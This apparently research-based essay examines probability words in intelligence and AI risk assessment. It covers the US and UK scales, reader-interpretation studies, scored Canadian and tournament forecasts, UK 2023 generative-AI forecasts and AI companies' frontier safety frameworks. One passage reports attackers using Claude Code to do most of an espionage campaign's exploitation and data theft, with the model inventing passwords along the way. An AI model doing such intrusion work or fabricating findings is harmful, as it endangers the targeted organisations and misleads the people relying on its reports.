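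Kent kept "possible" out of the probability bands. Analysts could use it for an important event whose odds nobody could estimate, but never with an adjective such as "serious" or "distinct", which suggests odds without specifying them. Kent also disliked stacked hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" means about 56%, which is lower than most writers intend.

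In one of Kent's examples, Castro is "unlikely" to try to shoot down a U-2 spy plane before November 1965, which Kent translates as a chance of around 25%. This comes close to a checkable statement. Another example is a forecast about whether a country will lengthen the runways at an airfield: "sooner or later they probably will". Kent's table gives "probably" a number, but the forecast has no deadline, so it can never turn out wrong.

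Kent called the table's opponents "poets". They thought it gave language a bogus precision, and Kent took them to believe that a writer could convey only a general sense of uncertain matters. He conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chose the word.

A CIA survey that appeared alongside Kent's essay partly supports both camps. For "highly likely", about 80% of analysts and 81% of policy staff gave figures within 10 points of their own group's most common answer. But the most common answer was 90% among the analysts and 80% among the policy staff. For "serious possibility", only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy staff were that close to their group's most common answer.

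### The US and UK scales

Kent gave up on getting an agreed vocabulary. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a later CIA article. A lasting standard came only after the intelligence failure over Iraq. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress called for evaluations of whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 put this into practice in 2007. Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, note that nearly all intelligence organisations that adopted such policies after Iraq chose standardised words.

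The US scale below comes from *Analytic Standards*, the version of Directive 203 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2015 and amended in 2022. The UK scale is the probability yardstick, an official table that ties words to numerical ranges. It comes from *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for UK analysts. The UK government also used the yardstick in a 2023 assessment of generative AI.

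| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
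| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

An analyst who puts an event at 42% would call it "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London. "Realistic possibility" breaks Kent's rule about adjectives, although the yardstick defines it numerically. "Likely" varies even more. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 60–90% at NATO, 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

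Neighbouring US bands share a boundary, so a 20% chance can be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The UK bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to round it to 20% or 25%, and that choice determines the word. The UK yardstick also has no term for exactly 50%.

Both scales are weakest for very low probabilities, which a register of AI disasters most needs to express. The US scale has no term for probabilities below 1%. The UK's "remote chance" covers both a one-in-a-million event and a one-in-25 event, although the second is 40,000 times as likely. If a register rated 20 risks as "remote chance", the expected number of events could be anything from almost none to one. Words on neither scale, such as the "very low" that Anthropic has used for some risks, have no official range.

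A yardstick lets outsiders score a forecast made in words, but only roughly, because each word covers a range of probabilities. For US analysts, "likely" covers 55% to 80%. If the event happens, the forecast's Brier score is 0.20 at 55% and 0.04 at 80%. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.30 and 0.64. A scorer can use the midpoint, 67.5%, but should announce this beforehand, since an author could otherwise later claim whichever end of the range gives the better score.

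In its standard on accuracy, ODNI tells analysts to address "the likelihood, timing, and nature of the outcome or development", and adds that clear meaning allows others to assess accuracy later. These three elements are close to the probability, time window and defined event of a checkable statement. The seven-band scale covers only likelihood, so an analyst can use it correctly and still leave out the date.

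### Why both countries keep confidence apart

ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. If an analyst writes, "We assess with high confidence that an attack is unlikely," a hurried reader may conclude that an attack is very unlikely, although "unlikely" can mean a probability of up to 45% on the US scale. Separate sentences let the reader see that the analyst has good evidence for a probability that may be quite large.

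Some estimates have left out the likelihood. Wheaton's *Looking at the Fine Print* discusses a US estimate on Iran that expressed "high confidence" with no word for how probable the judgement was. Readers of such a sentence learn something about the evidence but have to guess the probability.

PHIA uses separate ratings of high, moderate or low confidence. Analysts choose a rating by considering their information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They then explain what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Volatility matters for AI because a new model could make an estimate out of date within months, so even an estimate with good evidence behind it today may deserve a lower rating.

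Outcomes test the probability directly but the confidence rating only indirectly. An auditor with enough old judgements could check whether the low-confidence ones had worse scores, or whether analysts had revised them more often. If neither was true, readers would learn little from the ratings.

### Few readers look at the table

Official scales work only if readers know what the words stand for. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the US scale on 924 members of the public, more than half of them from Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the report writers meant.

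The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw only the words. Another could click a link to the official table, and a third could see the range by hovering over the word. The last group saw the range in brackets right after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the total span of the two. A reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, would score 53%, because the ranges share 10 points out of 19. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought this too harsh. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% scores only 60%, despite staying within the official 55–80%. They reanalysed the data using the share of each reader's range that fell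 inside the official one.

| What readers saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin's measure | Best estimates inside the official range, original analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The brackets did much better than the table on every measure. One reason is that only 47% of the people with a link clicked it, and those who did used it for an average of two sentences out of eight. Even among those who clicked, overlap on the original measure was only 44%. The participants had volunteered for a research project, and officials who read intelligence reports every week might remember the scale better. But AI risk registers and company reports have many occasional readers, who are probably more like the participants.

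Readers also disagreed more about the words that registers use most. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that people may get less practice judging unlikely events because they notice what happens more than what doesn't.

Experiments on climate reports found the same pattern with lower agreement. David Budescu and colleagues asked over 11,000 people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, although the IPCC means at least 90%. Wintle and colleagues report that printing the numbers beside the words, instead of giving people a link to the table, raised the average overlap from 18.5% to 33.6%. In an earlier survey by Budescu's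 team, readers' average best estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" were only 10 points apart, at 44% and 54%.

The IPCC's scale may be part of the cause, because it defines "likely" as anything above 66%, a range that includes everything it calls "very likely". Readers' beliefs about climate change also affected how they interpreted the words. Wintle and colleagues found no link between readers' political orientation and their best estimates for the intelligence sentences, but they did not ask about views on foreign policy. Strong opinions about AI could plausibly affect how readers interpret a word like "unlikely", as beliefs about climate change did with the IPCC's terms.

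EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* similarly summarises this research as showing that words alone cause serious misunderstandings and that a conversion table helps only slightly.

Organisations could also fit their scales to the way people already use the words. For *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked people what numbers they attach to each phrase and built new scales from the answers. One version sets the boundary between two neighbouring phrases at the number people are equally likely to associate with either. People understood these scales better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence.

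This approach is less promising for rare disasters, because people tend to read extreme words as meaning probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Participants in the study by Wintle and colleagues gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the US scale does. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for very small probabilities, such as 0–1%, but warn that readers may struggle to remember more than seven categories. A register can avoid this problem by stating the number, such as "0.1%".

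### Severity changes how people read the word

Wintle and colleagues cite earlier research showing that readers interpret vague probability words differently depending on how severe or memorable the consequences are. For example, readers may assign a different number to the same word when it describes the chance of death than when it describes the chance of infection. Wintle and colleagues did not vary severity in their own experiment, so it can't show how large the effect is.

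Even a modest effect would be a problem for a register that rates likelihood in words. Suppose a register's author uses "unlikely" to mean 25%, but readers take it to mean 20% for a short service outage and 30% for a fatal accident. Severity has then already influenced the readers' likelihood estimates, and a risk matrix counts it again on its other axis. Two entries with the same word would also no longer be comparable, although comparing entries is one of the main purposes of a register.

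Phrases that convey similar probabilities can also lead people to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was said to have "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was said to be "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. "Some possibility" makes people think of reasons why the treatment might work, while "quite uncertain" makes them think of reasons why it might not.

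Kent had similarly noticed that an analyst who follows the table and calls a 30% chance of an important event "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than intended, because a 30% chance of such an event is highly significant. In the UK yardstick, a rise from 35% to 40% is enough to move a risk from "unlikely" to a "realistic possibility", and a reader may feel that the analyst has switched from reassuring them to warning them.

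### The case for words

PHIA uses words to avoid false precision, because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. Many professionals also find words a more natural way to express vague beliefs.

A numerical range largely addresses the concern about precision, and readers also seem to understand it better than a word alone. Mandel and Irwin describe an experiment in which 1,202 people read a forecast that used NATO's scale. Their interpretations matched the scale better when they saw a range, with or without the word, than when they saw only the word.

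Mandel and Irwin prefer numerical ranges without words, because a range in brackets after a word can mislead. In "likely (55–80%)", the numbers define "likely", but a reader may think they show the analyst's uncertainty about this particular event. The analyst might believe the chance is 75–85%, which covers parts of two US bands. If the register gives only "75–85%", the reader learns what the analyst believes. An author who wants to keep the word can put the analyst's own range beside it and state that the numbers take precedence.

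Experience in Canada suggests that analysts can get used to numbers. From 2004 to 2011 Alan Barnes, who ran an intelligence unit there, had analysts put figures from 0/10 to 10/10 beside their probability words. In one forecast, they called it "very unlikely (1/10)" that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. Wintle and colleagues report that staff resisted at first, partly because percentages looked like scientific measurements. Barnes reported that they later got used to the figures and paid closer attention to their judgements. This is one manager's account of one unit, without a comparison group, but it shows that a working intelligence office could use numbers for years.

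*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that numbers made a forecaster more credible when a low-probability forecast proved inaccurate, less credible when a low-probability forecast proved accurate, and made no difference for high-probability forecasts. Words conveyed implied recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, and numbers did the reverse. Words might therefore have some use in a planning register meant to prompt action, as long as the register also records a number so that people can check the prediction.

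People who want to persuade have another reason to choose words over numbers. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which senders described either the probabilities of abstract events to online participants or the findings of economics papers to government policymakers. The senders could use numbers or ordinary language, and those with an incentive to push the reader in one direction used language strategically. Many analysts write "unlikely" out of habit or caution, so the word alone doesn't show that a writer is hiding something. But a company that wants permission to release a model has an interest in how readers judge the model's risks, so those readers have good reason to ask for the number.

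### Language models use the words differently

Language models now write and summarise documents that contain these words, so how the models use them matters too. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their numbers for the other expressions were generally higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people.

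When a model writes that a failure is "unlikely", a person may therefore assume a lower probability than the model associates with the word. The size of this effect in real documents is uncertain because the experiment presented the words on their own and used only one set of instructions for each task.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent. They gave a model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Four models had average errors above 25 points, which is the error a model would get by always answering 50. Stronger models have appeared since, but a company that uses a small, cheap model to convert between words and numbers should test it first.

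Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when it described a statement they treated as true than one they didn't. The effect was much larger than in people. A model that converts someone else's risk register into percentages could therefore mix in its own estimate of the risks.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' hedges help predict if their answers are right in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They compiled a table of what 115 expressions mean to people and used it to convert the hedges of two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, into numbers. In seven of eight tests, these numbers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, which used GPT-4o on a set of maths problems, they did worse than chance.

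*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes one way to close the gap, a method that makes models choose hedges according to what people take them to mean. Duan and colleagues instead kept the models unchanged and replaced the table's number for each expression with one based on how often the model's answers were correct when it used that expression. Their method performed about as well as methods that need many repeated answers to the same question.

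An auditor could do the same with an organisation's old reports. If events it called "unlikely" happened 35% of the time, readers should take its "unlikely" to mean about 35%, whatever the official scale. The auditor would need many dated statements with known outcomes, especially for rare events. By the rule of three, even if the organisation made 60 independent "remote chance" statements and none of the events happened, that would only just support the claim that the true rate was below 5%.

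## What happened when dated probabilities were scored

At least one intelligence office, Alan Barnes's Canadian unit covering the Middle East and Africa, has kept enough forecasts with numerical probabilities for such an audit. Its analysts gave probabilities out of ten, but only in internal versions of their reports, so the officials who received the finished versions never saw them. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored the forecasts that 15 of the unit's analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. Two outside experts decided whether each event had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked.

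The reports contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts. Of these, 372 used words such as "could" or "might", which were too imprecise to convert into a number. Another 381 had a number but described the event too loosely to tell clearly whether it had happened. Mandel and Barnes dropped 48 more for other reasons and scored the remaining 1,514. About a third of the forecasts went unscored, mostly because of their wording, even though the unit generally tried to make its judgements specific.

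The scored forecasts were very accurate. Analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Giving the events' overall frequency as the forecast every time would have scored 0.240. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Mandel and Barnes suggest accountability helped, since the Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers while Tetlock's experts were anonymous. The two groups also answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

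The result remains good when the unclear forecasts are included. The average score worsens only to 0.090 if ambiguous outcomes count as partial ones, and to 0.097 in a separate check that treats every "could" or "might" as 50%. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) tested whether easy questions could explain the good result. They had 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them by translating the probability words into numbers. Accuracy was again very good, and the reports' key judgements did as well as the rest.

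Some forecasts had no deadline. One gave a 9/10 chance, with no time limit, that distrust between a country and a group would stop them from forming a stronger alliance. For these forecasts, the scorers used the report's overall timeframe. This works if a report clearly covers the next six months or year, but a risk register that stays in use for many years has no such default.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they rated likely happened even more often than they forecast, and events they rated unlikely happened even less often. The underconfidence was greater on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes show that a simple conversion table could cut the typical distance between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The table changes 7.5/10 to 9/10 and 2.5/10 to 1/10, for example. But it also changes 1/10 to zero, which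 would be reckless if the event were a catastrophe. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own records before making their forecasts more extreme.

### What rounding to a few bands costs

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a planned invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with this story and then measures a second problem with using words, which remains even when every reader knows the official scale. Each word covers a range of probabilities, so a forecast that uses one doesn't distinguish, say, 58% from 77%.

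Friedman and colleagues took their data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They rounded each volunteer's percentage to the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores.

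Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, for a score of 0.0004. On a scale with three equal bands, the 2% falls in the lowest band, 0 to 33%, and is replaced by the band's midpoint, about 17%. The score worsens to 0.028, and the forecaster loses credit for having judged the event very unlikely.

The table shows how much worse the scores became. "Superforecasters" were the top 2% of performers each year.

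| Scale | All forecasters, mean | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official US scale (seven bands) | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

For superforecasters, the medians are a better guide, because even a small rise from a score close to zero is a large percentage increase.

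For most people, then, a well-designed seven-band scale loses very little. The main reasons to print numbers beside the official US terms are that readers interpret the words badly and that the best forecasters need the numbers. The case against three bands is much stronger, and risk registers often use "low, medium, high".

The official scale probably does better than seven equal bands because it has narrow bands at the ends. With equal bands, every probability from 0 to 14% becomes 7%. When Friedman and colleagues applied this rounding to superforecasters' forecasts in that range, the Brier scores worsened by 86% on average and by a median of 32%. Among forecasters as a whole, the median score improved slightly, evidently because many people's very low probabilities were overconfident and rounding raised them. A register that distinguishes 1% from 5% can therefore convey real information,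 but readers have more reason to trust the distinction if the person making it has a good forecasting record.

Forecasters' education, numeracy and thinking style predicted very little about how finely they could usefully divide the probability scale. An hour of training in probability helped, as did working in a team. Kent's "poets" could probably learn to use percentages if they practised. The researchers rounded the forecasts afterwards, so the study can't show what would have happened if the volunteers had used words from the start.

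### AI milestones in the 2022 tournament

AI has been harder to forecast. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. They included experts on those threats and superforecasters with good records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities both groups had given to results that AI later achieved.

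| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score would be about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' would be 0.84, which is hardly better. The logarithmic score separates the groups more clearly because it depends on the ratio between their probabilities, and the experts thought the result almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

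If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models lay behind all of them, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Other contests also make it less clear which group to trust. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional superforecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in a 2021 contest run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters' predictions were too low again, but those of AI experts were even lower.

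In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts expected too much of green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Assuming that every technology would advance faster than forecast would have made the AI forecasts more accurate but these forecasts less accurate.

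Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

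Correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament's organisers had hoped that early results would show whose views on long-term risk to believe, but neither people who feared extinction from AI nor people who dismissed it could cite better forecasting as evidence for their view.

This is weak evidence that no link exists, because the groups differed little in accuracy and only a few of the questions were about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers only questions that resolved within about three years, and more will resolve in 2030.

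### The UK's 2023 forecasts about generative AI

Governments rarely publish AI risk forecasts with both a probability scale and an end date. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* has both, so its claims should be easy to score. It is an annex to *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the government published on 25 October 2023 to inform that year's AI Safety Summit. The online version was updated in April 2025, but the only listed change is a new annex, and the forecasts match those in the original PDF.

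The probabilities are clear wherever the analysts used a term from the yardstick. "Unlikely" means 25–35% and "highly unlikely" means 10–20%, so a scorer can use the midpoints, 30% and 15%. Asking readers what number they think a sentence implies would be less reliable. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* concerns a study in which people inferred probabilities from US intelligence reports in this way. Their numbers correlated strongly with their own forecasts of the events.

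The timeframe is less clear, because claims in the UK assessment run "to 2025" or "by 2025", and either phrase could mean the start or the end of that year. The summary uses "by 2025" for the claim that generative AI is more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. The main text repeats the claim for "the next 18 months", which ended in late April 2025. A scorer therefore has three possible deadlines, with a year between the earliest and the latest.

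**Open models.** The assessment rates open-source models, which anyone can download and run, as "highly unlikely to be more capable than leading commercial frontier models by 2025". Open models did not overtake them. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months on its index of general capability. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that, on another benchmark, open models had not caught up with OpenAI's o1 after 11 months.

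The assessment does not define "more capable", so it is unclear whether an open model that beat one leading company's best product, but not another's, would count. The vagueness matters little here, because all three measures give the same answer whichever deadline is used. The 15% forecast has a Brier score of about 0.02.

**The pace of progress.** The analysts thought it "unlikely that the pace of technological development will slow" in the period. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Other models improved by only 6 points a year. The overall trend doesn't look like a slowdown, and a 30% forecast of one would score 0.09. This result is less certain than the one on open models, because judging whether the pace slowed requires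 a comparison with the pace before October 2023, which the assessment doesn't measure. With a deadline at the start of 2025, only the first few months of the faster trend would count.

**Hacking.** The analysts also judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". At first sight they were right. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, states that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review* explains that AI systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they were doing and needed people to help them recover from simple errors.

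However, one case from the period comes close. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic describes an operation it detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Claude found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and extracted data. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

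Whether this campaign counts against the forecast depends on what "fully automate" and "by 2025" mean, and the claim defines neither. The campaign doesn't count if "fully automate" means that no person takes part. It does count if the phrase means that AI carries out nearly all the technical work and "by 2025" means by the end of that year. On a third reading, AI must be able to replace human hackers on any kind of target, and nothing reported in the period came near that. The 30% forecast scores 0.09 if the event did not happen and 0.49 if it did. The lower, better score is probably the fair one because "fully" is a strong word, but the person who wrote the claim should not decide that afterwards.

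*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two excuses that forecasters use when a prediction fails: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. Someone who had predicted full automation by 2025 could use both. The spying campaign was nearly automatic, and by August 2026 *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reported that autonomous end-to-end intrusion into weakly defended company networks was "no longer confined to a small set of closed models". Defining "fully" rules out the first excuse and setting a firm deadline the second. The later development would still matter just as much to someone responsible for a network.

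In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published related forecasts in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which rates "more advanced uses" of AI in cyber operations as "unlikely to be realised before 2025". The deadline is clear, but it is unclear which uses would qualify as "more advanced". Elsewhere the assessment uses timeframes of "two years", "eighteen months" and "to 2025". It assumes that no significant breakthrough in transformative AI occurs in the period, though people could easily disagree about what counts as one.

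By May 2025 the wording had improved. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* rates the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" as unlikely "to 2027" and adds that skilled people will need to remain in the loop. A campaign in which people still make the main decisions therefore would not count as one. But readers still have to guess whether the period includes 2027 itself, and whether a break-in at a poorly defended company is "advanced".

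**Fraud and malware.** The 2023 assessment rates it "highly likely" that criminals' use of generative AI will accelerate the frequency and sophistication of several crimes, including scams, ransomware and voice cloning. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". Most readers would say the forecast came true, but to score it, we would need to know how fast each crime was growing before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It is also unclear whether all the listed crimes have to accelerate or just some.

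The next sentence of the assessment predicts that criminals "will be less likely to successfully exploit generative AI to create novel malware". "Less likely" is a comparison, not a probability. Black Hat MEA mentions AI-generated ransomware for sale on underground markets, but examples alone can't refute a claim that malware is less likely than fraud. It is also unclear how different a program must be from older ones to be "novel".

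| Claimed event | Stated chance | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models overtake leading commercial ones | 10–20% | No | 0.02 |
| Progress slows | 25–35% | Apparently not | 0.09 |
| AI fully automates hacking | 25–35% | Depends on "fully" and "by 2025" | 0.09 or 0.49 |
| AI accelerates fraud and other crimes | 80–90% | Probably, but data are lacking | None |
| Criminals create novel malware with AI | None given | No agreed test | None |

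The first two claims are a small success for the analysts. If the two outcomes are treated as independent, the analysts gave them a combined probability of about 60%, while someone who put every event at 50% would have given them 25%. That favours the analysts by 2.4 to 1, but someone who had put both events at 5% would have beaten them by 1.5 to 1. Five hand-picked claims can't show how good the assessment was overall, but they do show that adopting a yardstick solved only one of its problems.

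Some of its other forecasts could hardly have failed. The analysts wrote that there would "almost certainly be unanticipated risks", which nearly any surprise would confirm. Counting such statements would improve the average score without showing that anyone could tell a likely danger from an unlikely one.

### From ordinary questions to unprecedented ones

Good scores on ordinary questions do answer the common objection that subjective probabilities contain no real information. Analysts have no formula for politics, yet the Canadian analysts' probabilities closely matched what happened, and rounding tournament forecasts made them less accurate. An organisation that records such probabilities can also discover that its staff are too cautious or too bold, which it could not learn from forecasts worded only with "could" and "might".

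These results do little to show that the same people's estimates of an AI catastrophe can be trusted. The Canadian baseline score of 0.240 implies that about 40% or 60% of the forecast events happened, so the test was mostly about fairly common events. The analysts' scale had no values between 0 and 10%, so their record is no evidence that they could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. The tournament volunteers could use small percentages, but they made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether precision helps with forecasts several years ahead.

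Forecasting contests also tend to reward people who expect little to change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of its simple formulas partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or trends that moved slowly. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent average score and still miss an unprecedented disaster. The superforecasters similarly gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, even though they were as accurate as the experts over all the questions. This doesn't mean that the most pessimistic forecasters are right.

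Contest questions also have unusually clear-cut terms, which do not represent the messiness of real situations (*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, 2024). In a tournament, someone else has already decided what the event is and what evidence will settle it, so the scores don't measure skill at choosing questions. People who assess AI risk have to make those choices themselves, and they may leave out the scenario that matters most.

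A track record is most useful for questions similar to the ones that produced it. If an analyst has accurately forecast break-ins by AI agents for two years, a company could reasonably give more weight to that analyst's forecast of next year's number. The same record only slightly supports the analyst's estimate of how often a break-in would lead to a catastrophe, so the company should ask for the reasoning behind that estimate.

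## What AI companies' frameworks and risk reports say

AI companies have evidence that outside forecasters lack, such as test results for unreleased models and records of how their own staff use them, so they should be well placed to estimate the chance of a disaster involving one of their models. But in their public documents, they mostly describe what the models can do. Some companies define how bad a disaster must be to count, but companies hardly ever give its probability or a date.

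Anthropic's frontier safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company also publishes reports on how dangerous its models currently are, and expects to issue one every three to six months. The February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the current policy, and the August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July.

### How the frameworks define severe harm

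The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each type of risk it tracks. A model is "High" if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. For biological and chemical risks, a High model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. A Critical one could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not say what probability would be low enough.

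Google DeepMind comes closer to mentioning probability. Several thresholds in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, concern whether a model would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the amount of harm multiplied by its probability, so anyone applying this test needs at least a rough idea of both. The threshold definitions give no figure for either.

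Meta's framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic scenarios and works backwards to the abilities that each would require. Meta puts a model in its top risk category if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios. xAI's framework of August 2025 contains numbers, but they describe the model's behaviour. For example, the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. An outsider with the model and the questions could check that. A malicious user's chance of getting help could be higher than 5%, because the user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

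The table shows how far the definitions and ratings in these documents supply the three parts of a checkable statement about harm.

| Document | Severity | Probability | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | "Severe scale" | Part of "expected harm", but no figure | None |
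| Meta's framework, 2025 | Catastrophic scenarios | None | None |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | At least comparable to COVID-19 for new weapons, otherwise mostly "catastrophic" | Phrases such as "significantly more likely" | None |
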